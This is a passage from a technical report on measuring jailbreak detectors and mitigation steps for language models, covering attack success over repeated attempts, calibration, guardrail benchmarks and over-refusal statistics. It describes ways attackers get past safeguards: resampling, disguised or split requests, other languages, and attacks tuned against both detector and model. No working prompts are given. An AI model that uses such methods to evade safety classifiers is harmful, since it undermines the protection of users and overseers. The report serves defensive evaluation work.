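A later version adds the two stages' scores, weighting the first by 0.55 and the second by 0.45. Suppose the first stage sends anything that scores above −2 to the second, and the system blocks any exchange whose combined score is above 0. An exchange that scores −1 at the first stage and 2 at the second gets 0.55 × (−1) + 0.45 × 2 = 0.35, so the system blocks it. A strong signal from one stage can outweigh a weak one from the other. But an attacker who gets the first score down to −3 avoids the second classifier.

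### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

| Design in the example | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on mitigation with a hard block | 0.5% | 5% | 63% |
| Hard block | 8% | 57% | over 99.9% |
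| Gated mitigation | 12.5% | 74% | over 99.9% |

Even the strongest design in the example is more likely than not to fail against someone who can make 200 independent attempts. A limit of 10 attempts would reduce that risk to about 5%. The same limit reduces it much less for the other two designs, so it can't replace a low success rate per attempt.

An attacker can sometimes succeed by repeating an undisguised request, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plainly harmful requests to Llama 2, an old model. Their language-model grader found no harmful answers when the model answered each request once, but found at least one for 25 of the 50 requests when it answered each 100 times.

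Some of the outputs in that test were incoherent or off-topic. Repeated attempts also give a grader more chances to make a mistake, so it may report a success when the attacker has achieved nothing. If a grader wrongly calls 1% of safe answers harmful and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one success in 100 safe answers.

The formula also assumes a single value of *p*, whereas some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. Suppose half of all requests have a 1% chance per attempt and the other half never succeed. The average is still 0.5%, but after 200 attempts at each request the attacker will have succeeded on about 43% of them, not the 63% that the formula gives for the average. Applying the formula to each request separately and then averaging the results gives the correct figure.

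*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) predicts the success rate of repeated jailbreak attempts using a model in which difficulty varies between requests. Fitted to at most 100 random variations of each harmful prompt, the model predicted the success rates for up to 10,000 variations on small open models. As attempts increase, the result depends more on the hardest requests, so a curve fitted to the early attempts can be misleading. Biroli's model doesn't cover attackers who revise a prompt in response to refusals.

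*The Great Pretender* (2026) also gives each request its own success rate, but counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. A prompt that works 90% of the time would succeed in 10 out of 10 attempts only 35% of the time. This is a useful measure of an attack's reliability, but a defender who wants to prevent even one harmful answer needs to know the chance of at least one success.

Limits on attempts work best against an attacker who relies on luck. Franco found that when attackers revised their prompts, most successes came within the first one or two rounds, which a limit of 10 attempts might not prevent. An attacker may also open several accounts, or learn from each response. A fixed refusal sentence could make learning easier because it reveals that the detector fired, whereas a steered refusal may look like the model's own.

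The formula also doesn't cover attackers who share successful attacks, because later attempts then depend on an earlier discovery. People testing the later Anthropic system made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that works on more than five of eight target questions. Anyone who obtained such an attack afterwards would need very few attempts.

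### Do the conditions conflict?

Against a hard block, an attacker needs a single prompt that both evades the detector and elicits a harmful answer, and a change that helps with one may hinder the other. For example, a user seeking the recipe for the house sauce might describe it in riddles so obscure that the detector doesn't flag them, but the chatbot may not understand them either and may give the wrong recipe.

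Meeting one condition doesn't guarantee the other. In one of Derya and Sunar's experiments, an attack aimed only at weakening the model's refusals produced candidate prompts for 98 of 100 harmful requests, but only 6 of these both escaped JBShield and got a harmful answer. Another attack, aimed only at the detector, got past it for 94 requests, but only half of those prompts produced harmful answers.

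Derya and Sunar then designed a detector to make the conditions conflict. It takes 15 measurements of how the model's hidden states line up with refusal, across several layers and tokens, and flags any prompt with an unusual pattern. Weakening the refusal tends to make the pattern unusual. Their best attack, which used full knowledge of the detector, got the model to comply on about 95% of prompts but succeeded against the whole system on only 7%. It also needed 13 times as many search steps as their attack on JBShield.

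This is good evidence of a conflict, but only for one model, Llama 3 8B, and one family of attacks. The same detector caught just 58% of prompts from an existing attack that rewrites requests in fluent language, even though that attack wasn't designed to evade it. Bach and colleagues also report a conflict, since every version of the attacks they tried that escaped their detector failed to produce harmful content. But they varied only one setting of each attack and didn't test an attacker who optimises directly against the detector.

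Evasion can make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions, which it answered with 74.2% accuracy. When they disguised the questions using two attacks that had got past an earlier set of classifiers, accuracy fell to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. A harmful answer of that quality might be of little use to an attacker.

More capable models lose less performance when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. Losses were larger on tasks that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on a longer, multi-step task, even a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%.

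The strongest attack in those tests evaded Anthropic's deployed classifier 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the three protected models' performance by less than 5%. Versions that evaded the classifier better didn't make the answers any worse. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks to reduce a model's capability when arguing that a system is safe.

A builder who suspects a conflict therefore has to test it with an attacker who pursues both aims. Zhang and colleagues did this in the attacks on language-model detectors described earlier, using an adjustable weight to balance evasion against getting a harmful answer. The weight can decide the result. *TriScore* (2026), a study of image classifiers, measured how often an altered image both fooled the classifier and escaped a detector set to flag 5% of normal images. For one classifier, the rate was 16% when the attacker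 ignored the detector, 99% when the attacker put moderate weight on evading it, and 22% when the attacker put the most weight on evading it. A tester who tried only the two extremes would have concluded that the two aims conflict and that the system resists most attacks.

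## Measuring the detector by itself

To measure a detector alone, a tester sends it jailbreaks and harmless requests and records which ones it flags, without involving the mitigation step. The tester first decides what the detector should catch, then sets its threshold using harmless traffic and reports its detection rate for each kind of attack. Finally, the tester repeats the measurement with attacks and harmless requests that were not used to set up the detector.

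### What the detector should catch

A tester can measure how well a detector catches harmful requests, attempted jailbreaks, or only the prompts that get a harmful answer from the undefended model. Someone who plainly asks the sauce maker's chatbot for the recipe makes a forbidden request but doesn't attempt a jailbreak. Asking in riddles is an attempted jailbreak, though it may fail. The scene with the old cook belongs to all three categories.

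Suppose a test set contains 100 plain requests for the recipe, 100 disguised requests and 200 harmless requests. The model always refuses the plain requests, but 40 of the disguised ones work. The detector flags 95 of the plain requests, 60 of the disguised ones and 10 of the harmless ones. Only 10 of the 60 disguised requests it flags would have worked.

| What the detector should catch | Flagged | Detection rate |
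|---|---|---|
| Any request for the recipe | 155 of 200 | 77.5% |
| Any disguised request | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Any prompt that works on the undefended model | 10 of 40 | 25% |

The false positive rate also depends on the definition. It is 5% when calculated from the 200 harmless requests. If the tester adopts the last definition and treats everything else as a negative, the rate rises to 155 of 360, or 43%, mostly because flagged attempts that failed to get the recipe now count as false positives. It's safer to calculate the rate from harmless requests only and report failed attacks separately.

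Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, argue that a prompt should be judged by the response it is likely to get. They gathered 500 harmless and 2,194 harmful requests for models that take images and text, and had five language models vote on whether each answer was harmful. Of the harmful requests, 578 got a refusal, 269 got a warning or some other safe reply, and 1,347 got a harmful answer.

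A detector that flagged all 2,194 harmful requests and none of the harmless ones would be perfect at catching harmful requests. If it were judged by whether the answers were harmful, it would wrongly flag 847 of the 1,347 requests that got safe answers, or 63%. An existing detector called LoD had nearly the same result in tests with the open model LLaVA 1.6, missing 0.3% of the requests that led to harmful answers and flagging 62.5% of those that led to safe ones. Li and Zhan call the second figure over-refusal, but LoD may have been flagging harmful requests, as its developers trained it to do. They also use the term more broadly than this report, which applies it only to harmless requests.

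They then retrained LoD's classifier with labels based on the responses. It now flagged only 11.2% of the requests that led to safe answers, but it missed 9.5% of those that led to unsafe ones. Their own detector, OutGuard, which also uses the hidden states of the answer, flagged 7.5% and missed 5.5%. Most of the drop in unnecessary flags therefore came from changing the labels, not from the new detector.

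Labels based on responses have drawbacks. They apply to only one model, so a builder who changes the model has to collect them again. A model that refuses a prompt once may answer it on another try. The labels also depend on the grader's cut-off. Li and Zhan counted scores of 3 to 5 as harmful, while Wang and colleagues counted only a 5.

With a hard block, flagging a harmful request that the model would have refused does little harm, since the user gets a refusal either way, but it can make the detector look more useful than it is. Testers can avoid this by reporting one detection rate for all attempted jailbreaks and another for those that work on the undefended model. The second rate requires the undefended model's answers, which attack studies often already have because most of them tested models without filters, as *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026) points out.

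### Setting the threshold

The tester sets the threshold with harmless requests that won't appear in the final test. If the tester used the same requests for both, the measured false positive rate would be the one the tester had chosen.

To find a detector's false positive rate at a given threshold, the tester has to count how many harmless requests score above it. A threshold of 0.99 doesn't guarantee a rate of 1%, even though the score may look like a probability. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, warn that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident.

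A formula from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics, turns this count into a rule. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, use it for a different purpose, but it works here too. For a new prompt and *n* harmless calibration prompts:

*p* = (1 + number of calibration prompts that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

If the detector flags a prompt only when *p* is 5% or less, its expected false positive rate is at most 5%, provided that new harmless requests resemble the calibration prompts. With 200 calibration prompts, the detector flags a new prompt if no more than nine of them score at least as high, because 10/201 is just under 5%. The smallest possible *p* is then 1/201, or about 0.5%, so a limit of 0.1% requires more calibration prompts, at least 999.

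Zhang and colleagues allowed ten false alarms in 200 harmless prompts, which sets the threshold only roughly. The true false-alarm rate on more prompts of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 9%. To measure a rate of 0.1% to within about a fifth of its value, a tester needs roughly 100 false alarms, which means 100,000 harmless prompts.

### Detection rates by attack

Wang and colleagues tested 13 versions of nine guardrails against nine kinds of attack. They report the attack success rate separately from the "pass guardrail rate", which is the share of attack prompts that get past the guardrail, even if the model then refuses to help. For a guardrail that checks prompts, the detection rate is 100% minus the pass rate.

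The table shows six of the guardrails in front of Llama 3 8B, with five of the nine attacks and the average for all nine. The last column is the attack success rate for the whole system, which was 23.7% with no guardrail.

| Guardrail | Hand-written jailbreaks | Requests split into parts | Requests in Bengali | Scripted conversations | Adaptive conversations | Average detection | Attack success |
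|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 43.7% | 16% | 4.8% | 3.3% | 0% | 29.6% | 22.7% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 6% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 40.3% | 16.3% |
| SelfDefend | 71.5% | 87% | 41.6% | 23.3% | 3% | 63.9% | 15.0% |
| WildGuard | 96.7% | 50% | 20.3% | 24.3% | 2% | 64.8% | 14.3% |
| GuardReasoner | 99.1% | 64% | 65.1% | 26.0% | 4% | 72.0% | 13.5% |
| Gradient Cuff | 94.2% | 87% | 85.1% | 35.2% | 29% | 73.1% | 14.8% |

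Llama Guard flagged nearly 30% of the attacks but lowered the attack success rate by only one percentage point, so most of the prompts it caught must have been ones Llama 3 would have refused anyway. Gradient Cuff had the highest average detection rate, yet more attacks succeeded against it than against GuardReasoner or WildGuard.

The average detection rate also depends on how the tester weights the attacks. There were 1,000 hand-written jailbreaks, 315 requests in Bengali and 600 scripted conversations. Prompt Guard caught every hand-written jailbreak and almost nothing else, so its average is 33% if the three attacks count equally and 52% if each prompt does. A builder couldn't tell from either average which attacks it missed.

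The detection rates aren't a fair ranking, because Wang and colleagues didn't set the guardrails to the same false positive rate. Gradient Cuff raised the most false alarms on ordinary requests, and SelfDefend, WildGuard and GuardReasoner all had relatively high false positive rates on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. With thresholds set to raise fewer false alarms, they would have caught fewer attacks.

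Some of the attacks also adapt to the system they target, so each guardrail received different prompts from them. This makes the results more realistic but harder to compare. Other attacks, such as the hand-written jailbreaks, used the same prompts for every guardrail.

Three of the guardrails also came in versions that check the model's response. The pass rates for these versions equal their attack success rates on every attack, which suggests that Wang and colleagues counted a pass only if the response was harmful. These pass rates therefore don't measure the same thing as the pass rates for checking prompts. GuardReasoner had a pass rate of 14.1% when it checked responses, the best of all the guardrails, and 28.0% when it checked prompts. Its attack success rate was slightly better when it checked prompts, at 13.5% against 14.1%.

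SmoothLLM raised the average attack success rate to 30.3%, and raised the rate for scripted conversations from 22.7% to 89.3%. SmoothLLM changes the prompts that the model reads, so its effect on the answers doesn't depend only on what it flags.

Results for each attack can help a builder decide which detectors to combine. On the six attacks where every guardrail was tested on the same prompts, SelfDefend missed an average of 33% of prompts and WildGuard missed 35%, but WildGuard did better on hand-written jailbreaks and SelfDefend did better on requests split into parts. A system that flags anything either detector flags can't miss more of any attack than the better detector does, so the pair's average miss rate is at most 26%. However, the system also raises every false alarm that either detector raises.

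Each rate needs a confidence interval. The rates for several attacks are whole percentages, which suggests that Wang and colleagues used 100 prompts per attack. If GuardReasoner caught 64 of 100 prompts and WildGuard caught 50, their 95% intervals are about 54% to 73% and 40% to 60%, which overlap. Comparing the two detectors prompt by prompt would show any difference more clearly.

These intervals assume that the prompts are independent. A hundred harmful requests in the same disguise are closer to one test than to a hundred, since a detector that recognises the disguise may catch them all. It helps to report how many different disguises a test set contains and to calculate the interval by resampling whole groups of prompts that share a disguise.

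### Delay, false alarms and overall rankings

Wang and colleagues also measured each guardrail's delay, graphics memory use and false positive rate. Most guardrails added no more than half a second to harmless requests. GuardReasoner used the most memory and added the longest delay when checking prompts, because it writes out its reasoning first.

WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts when it saw only the prompt, but fewer than 5% when it also saw the response. An ordinary answer probably clarifies what an ambiguous prompt meant.

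To rank the guardrails, Wang and colleagues rescaled five measures to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. Prompt Guard came first, although it let through 60% of attacks. The version of Llama Guard that checks responses came second, with an attack success rate of 22.5%, barely better than no guardrail. GuardReasoner came last, although it had the lowest attack success rate when it checked prompts.

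This ranking gives memory use the same weight as the attack success rate, so a fast detector that stops very few attacks can rank above a slow but effective one. A builder would do better to set limits on delay, memory and false alarms, discard any detector that exceeds them, and compare the detection rates of the rest.

### Unfamiliar attacks and unfamiliar users

According to *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, some defences can't handle new kinds of attack because their developers tuned them on a narrow range of jailbreaks. Splitting the prompts at random doesn't reveal this problem, because the same kinds of attack end up in both the tuning set and the test set. The tester has to reserve whole kinds of attack, and whole kinds of harmless request, for the test set.

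OutGuard's results show why testers need both a detector's miss rate and its false-alarm rate. On requests similar to its training data, with LLaVA as the model, OutGuard missed 5.5% of those that led to harmful answers and flagged 7.5% of those that led to safe ones. On two unfamiliar datasets, it missed only 2.1% but flagged 20.8%. Judged by detection rate alone, it would have seemed to do better on the unfamiliar data. On harmless requests written to sound dangerous, its over-refusal rate was 58%, the lowest of the six detectors in that test.

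Zhang and colleagues designed a detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), that needs no jailbreaks for training. It keeps a bank of harmless prompts and records how a new prompt's nearest harmless neighbours rank at each layer of the model. Harmless prompts tend to stay among harmless neighbours throughout, while jailbreaks tend to start near harmful requests and move towards harmless ones in later layers. A second component, trained only on harmless prompts, flags any unusual sequence of rankings.

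MTK was tested on four language models against ten attacks and compared with seven other defences. On Llama 2 7B, it caught 95% of jailbreaks, with a false positive rate of 5% on ordinary prompts and 2% on harmless prompts containing alarming words. Detectors rarely raise fewer false alarms on prompts with alarming words than on ordinary ones. The 5% rate on ordinary prompts would still be high if every flagged prompt were blocked outright.

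Zhang and colleagues also estimate how often an attack both works and escapes detection:

estimated rate = attack success rate × (1 − detection rate)

The attack success rate here is measured on the model without the detector. The formula is correct only if the detector catches working and failing attacks equally often. Suppose half of all attacks work and the detector catches half. The formula gives 25%, but the true rate is zero if the detector catches exactly the attacks that work, and 50% if it catches exactly those that don't. The error was small in the attack on HiddenDetect because it caught almost nothing, but the error could be large for a better detector. Counting the attacks that both evade the detector and work on the model avoids the assumption.

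Attackers may also switch to a new method after the builder has set the threshold. Qian and colleagues try to notice this from a run of attack prompts instead of judging each one separately. Their monitor, Persist-3, uses examples of several known attack methods and tests whether any of these could have produced the recent prompts:

1. For each prompt, it measures how far the model's hidden state lies from the examples of each known method.
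2. It turns each distance into a *p* with the formula given earlier, using examples of that attack method in place of harmless prompts.
3. It averages −ln *p* over the last ten prompts, separately for each method. A high average means that the method is a poor explanation.
4. It takes the lowest of these averages and raises an alarm if this stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

Suppose there are two known methods, with 99 examples of each, and the threshold is 2. Prompts from the first method might average 1.0 when compared with that method and 4.6 with the second. The lower average is below 2, so the monitor raises no alarm. Prompts from a new method might average 3.8 and 4.6. The monitor raises an alarm because even the lower average is above 2.

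Qian and colleagues chose the threshold using only known attacks, which is the right procedure for a test on unseen attacks. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the unseen sources (a source is an attack method applied to a particular model). An alternative that accumulates evidence over the whole history detected 64.8%, but old prompts can keep influencing it after an attacker switches methods, whereas Persist-3's decisions depend only on the last 12 prompts.

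They then added each monitor to two existing detectors, MTK and Prompt Guard 2. The combined systems escalated 7 to 10 percentage points more of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded, for example by sending them to a stricter review. After an alarm, though, the system escalates every later prompt in the stream, whatever it contains. The threshold also guarantees a limit on false alarms only for streams of known attacks, not for ordinary users, whose requests might also look unlike every known attack.

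### One real jailbreak in 106 flags

Test sets often contain equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, as Zhang and colleagues' do, but jailbreaks may be very rare in real traffic. Suppose one request in 10,000 is a jailbreak, and the detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. In a million requests, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
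| 100 jailbreaks | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The detector raises 10,094 flags, and 95 of them are real, or about 1 in 106. In general, if *r* is the share of requests that are jailbreaks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate:

share of flags that are real = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

This share is also called precision. Catching every jailbreak would barely raise it, to 1 in 101, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 1 in 12. For half of all flags to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless request in 10,500. With MTK's 95% detection rate and 5% false positive rate, 1 flag in 527 would be real.

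The effect on users depends on what the system does with a flagged request. A hard block would refuse nearly 10,000 harmless requests out of the million, and a gated mitigation step would act on the same ones. Human reviewers would read about 105 harmless requests for each jailbreak they found.

A much larger share of the same detector's flags are correct where jailbreaks are more common. If one request in 100 from a group of suspicious accounts is a jailbreak, about half the flags on those accounts are correct. A builder can therefore reserve the most disruptive responses for accounts that have already been flagged several times.

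### Accuracy, F1 and area under the curve

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. On the million requests above, the detector is 99.0% accurate, but a detector that never flags anything would be 99.99% accurate.

F1 combines precision and the detection rate into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Because precision depends on how common jailbreaks are, F1 does too. The same detector has an F1 of 0.97 on a test set that is half jailbreaks and 0.02 on the million requests.

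A useless detector can also get a relatively high F1. In Li and Zhan's tests, a detector called QGuard flagged every request, yet it got an F1 of 0.67 with LLaVA because the test set was balanced. ProGuard, a poor detector that did let some harmless requests through, got 0.45.

QGuard scored 0.75 on another common measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, ahead of LoD at 0.53. On a balanced test set, a detector that can't tell any two prompts apart should score 0.5. QGuard's extra 0.25 probably comes from joining the two ends of the curve with a straight line, although QGuard has no results between them.

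"Area under the curve" usually means the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area equals the chance that a random jailbreak scores higher than a random harmless prompt. It doesn't depend on how common jailbreaks are, but it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use.

Suppose detector A scores 80% of jailbreaks above every harmless prompt and can't distinguish the other 20% from harmless ones. Its area under the ROC curve is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Detector B scores every jailbreak above 90% of harmless prompts but below the remaining 10%, which perhaps contain alarming words. Its area is also 0.9. At a false positive rate of 1%, detector A catches about 80% of jailbreaks and detector B catches none.

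Akinrele and Gowda examined this difference between ranking prompts well and making good decisions at a strict threshold. They studied prompt injection, which poses the same measurement problem. They compared detectors based on word patterns, meaning and trained language-model encoders, using three different splits of the data and several test sets unlike the training data. They also built a score from visible signs of an attack, such as text that claims to be a system prompt or tries to give the model a new role.

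The encoders were best overall, including on the main set of unfamiliar data, but none was best on every test. The simple word-based detector was unexpectedly competitive on a benchmark with especially difficult harmless prompts. Adding the score for visible signs improved results slightly in some tests and helped at low false positive rates in the harder ones. A builder who picks a detector by its average ranking could therefore choose the wrong one for a strict limit on false positives.

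Akinrele and Gowda also discuss detectors that can pass uncertain cases to a more expensive model or a person. Results for such a detector should also include the share of requests it passes on. If it decides 90% of a million requests itself, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, it still passes on 100,000.

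## Measuring the mitigation step by itself

In a gated system, the mitigation step acts only on the prompts that the detector flags, so its results depend partly on the detector. A forced-on test removes this dependence by applying the mitigation step to every test prompt, flagged or not. For gated steering, the tester sets the gate *g* to 1 for every prompt and changes nothing else.

A good detector can hide a weak mitigation step. Suppose steering makes the model refuse every prompt, harmful or harmless. It would still look precise behind a detector that rarely flags harmless prompts, because few of them would reach it. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, steering Falcon-Mamba only when a detector fired cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 98% to 5%. Sending a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fired did just as well, so the steering added no protection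 of its own.

A poor detector can make a strong mitigation step look weak. If the detector flags only 30 of 100 jailbreaks that work on the undefended model, the attack success rate is 70% with a perfect mitigation step and 85% with one that fails half the time. Both systems look bad, although the first needs only a better detector.

A correct flag doesn't guarantee that the mitigation works. *CounterSteer* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, describes a defence that inserts text into the model's reasoning when a detector fires. Against attacks adapted to it, the defence often detected the attack and inserted the text, but the model carried out the attack anyway.

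*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compares a forced-on version, which applies one refusal vector to every prompt, with versions that put the same vector at the same strength behind different gates, on seven models. Its false positive rate is the share of 50 harmless prompts on which the defence fires. This measures only the gate, so a tester also has to check how the steering changed the answers.

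### Five sets of test prompts

| Test prompts | What the forced-on test measures |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that work on the undefended model | How much real harm the step prevents |
| Jailbreaks that the detector flags | How often the step fails in a gated system |
| Jailbreaks that the detector misses | What the step would add if it were always on |
| Harmless prompts that the detector flags | Whether wrongly flagged users get more than a hard block would give them |
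| Ordinary harmless prompts | What it would cost to leave the step on for everyone |

The first set matters because a mitigation step shouldn't get credit for a prompt the model would have refused anyway. The tester should run the undefended model on the same prompts, with the same settings and grader, and try each prompt several times. Plain harmful requests that the model normally refuses are also worth including, because a step that rewrites answers can turn a refusal into harmful help, as Aligner did in the tests described earlier.

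In this invented example, 200 jailbreaks work on the undefended model, and the detector flags 180 of them. The tester forces the mitigation step on and sorts every output into one of four groups:

| Test prompts | Harmful answer | Refusal | Useful safe answer | Broken text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 flagged jailbreaks | 9 | 120 | 30 | 21 |
| 20 missed jailbreaks | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 40 harmless prompts, wrongly flagged | 0 | 18 | 16 | 6 |
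| 400 ordinary harmless prompts | 0 | 12 | 372 | 16 |

The mitigation step fails on 5% of the jailbreaks the detector flagged but on 40% of those it missed. That could happen if the step relies on the same signal as the detector. With only 20 missed jailbreaks, the true failure rate on them could plausibly be from 22% to 61%.

As a gated system, this pair would let through 29 of the 200 jailbreaks, including the 20 that the detector misses and the 9 that the mitigation step fails to stop. A hard block would let through only the 20 misses. The gated step therefore allows 9 more harmful answers, but it also gives a useful answer to 16 of the 40 wrongly flagged users. Leaving the step on all the time would reduce the successful jailbreaks to 17, but 28 of 400 ordinary requests (7%) would end in a refusal or broken text. The model may refuse some of those requests even without the step, which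 is another reason to run the undefended model on the same prompts.

The tester also needs to check whether the 372 useful answers are as good as the undefended model's answers to the same prompts, because an answer can be fluent and safe but leave out half of what the user asked for.

### Refusals, useful answers and broken text

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of outputs that are hard to grade. Its defence is a small trained addition to the model that changes how the model represents harmful prompts. The defence has no detector and acts on every request, so the results are in effect from tests with the mitigation forced on.

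Some outputs began as if the model would comply, then turned into a refusal or safety advice. When asked for a guide to identity theft, for example, the model offered to explain how to protect oneself from it. In other outputs, which Wertheizer and colleagues call "hollow compliance", the model answered fluently but gave nothing an attacker could use. For instance, it presented a fictional mind-reading machine and treated a request about a bomb as one about a linen dress. All of these outputs are safe, but only the safety advice would be much use to an ordinary user.

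A broken output might consist of one word repeated dozens of times, or of random symbols. To count these, Wertheizer and colleagues introduce the Benign Garble Rate, which is the share of harmless prompts that get garbled text. They measure it on 1,320 harmless prompts that look suspicious, from a collection called OR-Bench. A classifier finds the garbled text, helped by simple checks for repetition and for a lack of common English words. (The last check could flag a perfectly good answer in another language.)

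Their results for Circuit Breakers, a method that retrains a model to disrupt its processing of harmful requests, show why this measure is needed. On Llama 3 8B, the method cut refusals of the OR-Bench prompts from 66.0% to 17.4%. However, 77.1% of the answers were garbled, so counting only refusals would have greatly overstated the improvement. The damage hardly showed in two broad tests of ability. The score fell by 1.6 points on MMLU and by 0.18 on MT-Bench, where a language model rates answers to general questions out of ten.

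Quality ratings can also be too high. The publicly released version of Circuit Breakers scored 7.20 on MT-Bench, against 6.44 for the undefended model. However, 75% of its responses continued into invented turns of conversation, and its first responses were 58% longer on average. Wertheizer and colleagues didn't look for the cause of the higher score, but the grader may have rewarded length.

### What a fallback model can still provide

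For a fallback, the forced-on test sends every test prompt straight to the weaker model and measures how much dangerous help an attacker can get from it. A jailbreak written for the stronger model may fail on the weaker one only because the weaker one can't follow it, so the tester should also develop attacks on the weaker model directly. Someone with relevant expertise then grades how complete and correct the answers are, and compares them with the stronger model's answers and with what a person could find without either model. If the sauce maker's fallback lists the right ingredients in the wrong quantities, a grader that records only whether the model complied would score that answer the same as the full recipe.

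Evaluators should make the same comparison on the harmless prompts. A weaker model might serve the drama student almost as well as the stronger one but do much worse for a chemist whose legitimate question has been flagged by mistake, and an average over easy questions would hide that loss.

### Skipping layers on 200 prompts

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* tests a mitigation step that skips some of the model's layers. The method has four stages:

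1. The researchers run labelled jailbreaks and harmless prompts through a model and record each layer's output.
2. For each layer, they stack the recordings into a three-dimensional array, with one axis for prompts, one for tokens and one for the numbers in the hidden state. A technique called tensor decomposition approximates this array as a sum of 20 simple patterns.
3. They train a classifier for each layer to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts, using how strongly each prompt matches the patterns.
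4. When a new prompt arrives, the classifiers estimate a jailbreak probability at each layer, and the system skips every layer where the estimate exceeds 0.7.

The probability at a layer is:

*p* = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*)

*z* holds the prompt's matches with the 20 patterns, *w* and *b* are learned, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If *w* · *z* + *b* is 1.2 at one layer, *p* is 0.77 and the system skips the layer. If it is 0.5 at another, *p* is 0.62 and the layer runs as usual. A second version skips only a layer's attention component, which moves information between tokens.

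The test used a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose refusals had been removed, so that the model's own safety training wouldn't affect the results for the mitigation step. The researchers sent it 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts. A language model graded the outputs, and people reviewed the ambiguous cases.

| What the system skips | Jailbreaks: safe or broken output | Jailbreaks: harmful answer | Harmless prompts: proper answer | Harmless prompts: broken output |
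|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 78 | 22 | 94 | 6 |
| Attention only | 61 | 39 | 92 | 8 |

The researchers call these four outcomes true positives, false negatives, true negatives and false positives, but the terms describe the model's answers, not a detector's flags, so the 78% is not a detection rate. It combines refusals, useful safe answers and broken text, because the researchers counted any disrupted output as a successful defence against a jailbreak.

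There is no result for the same model without the bypass. If all 100 jailbreaks would have worked, the bypass stopped 78% of them. If only 40 would have worked, and the bypass created no new harmful answers, it stopped 18 of 40, or 45%. A model without refusals probably complies with most jailbreaks, but some of the prompts may not produce harmful answers.

The results don't separate detection from mitigation either, since the system skips a layer only when that layer's classifier flags it. The researchers found that most of the 22 failures were prompts that repeatedly told the model to play a character without morals or refusals. Mitigation would be at fault if these prompts could still influence the model after the system skipped the most affected layers. Other attacks may have affected each layer so weakly that few crossed the threshold, which would be a failure of detection. To test mitigation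 by itself, a tester would have to choose in advance which layers to skip, for example by always skipping those that most often cross the threshold on jailbreaks.

A test of this size can show large differences. Skipping whole layers left 17 fewer harmful answers per 100 than skipping attention alone, and chance is unlikely to explain all of that gap, but the difference between 6 and 8 broken outputs on harmless prompts could easily be chance. The 95% interval is about 15% to 31% for the 22% attack success rate and about 3% to 12% for the 6% rate. Both intervals apply only to prompts similar to those tested. The test jailbreaks came from the same public collection as jailbreaks in the training data, and the study included no attacks built by an optimiser.

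### Five defences in the Security Cube

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, propose a set of measures called the Security Cube. It covers attacks, defences and graders. For a defence, it measures the added computation, the change in performance on ordinary tasks, and the relative drop in attack success:

defence success rate = (attack success without the defence − attack success with it) / attack success without it

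A drop from 50% to 10% gives a defence success rate of 80%, and so does a drop from 5% to 1%. A tester should therefore report the original rates as well.

Xu and colleagues applied five defences, one at a time, to two small open models. Self-Reminder, Aligner and Circuit Breakers act on every request, so these results show what each does without a detector. Llama Guard and Hidden State Guard are detectors that block. The percentages below are averages of the defence success rates for 13 attacks:

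| Defence | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Added seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder | 31% | 91% | 1.4 |
| Aligner | 45% | 39% | 29.7 |
| Circuit Breakers | 71% | 77% | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard | 69% | 58% | 0.8 |
| Hidden State Guard | 88% | 92% | 3.2 |

Self-Reminder's effectiveness depends heavily on the model. Xu and colleagues suggest that a safety reminder helps less when the model's own safety training is weak, as Mistral's is. A builder who changes the model therefore has to measure the mitigation step again.

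They conclude that filters that act before the model answers work best, and Hidden State Guard has the highest averages. But it was weak against two attacks. On Mistral, it cut the success of requests in other languages by only 20%, while Circuit Breakers cut it by 86%. It cut the success of one attack that develops over a long conversation by 32%, while Aligner cut it by 65%. A mitigation step can therefore be strong where a particular detector is weak, but measuring how much the combination gains requires running the two together.

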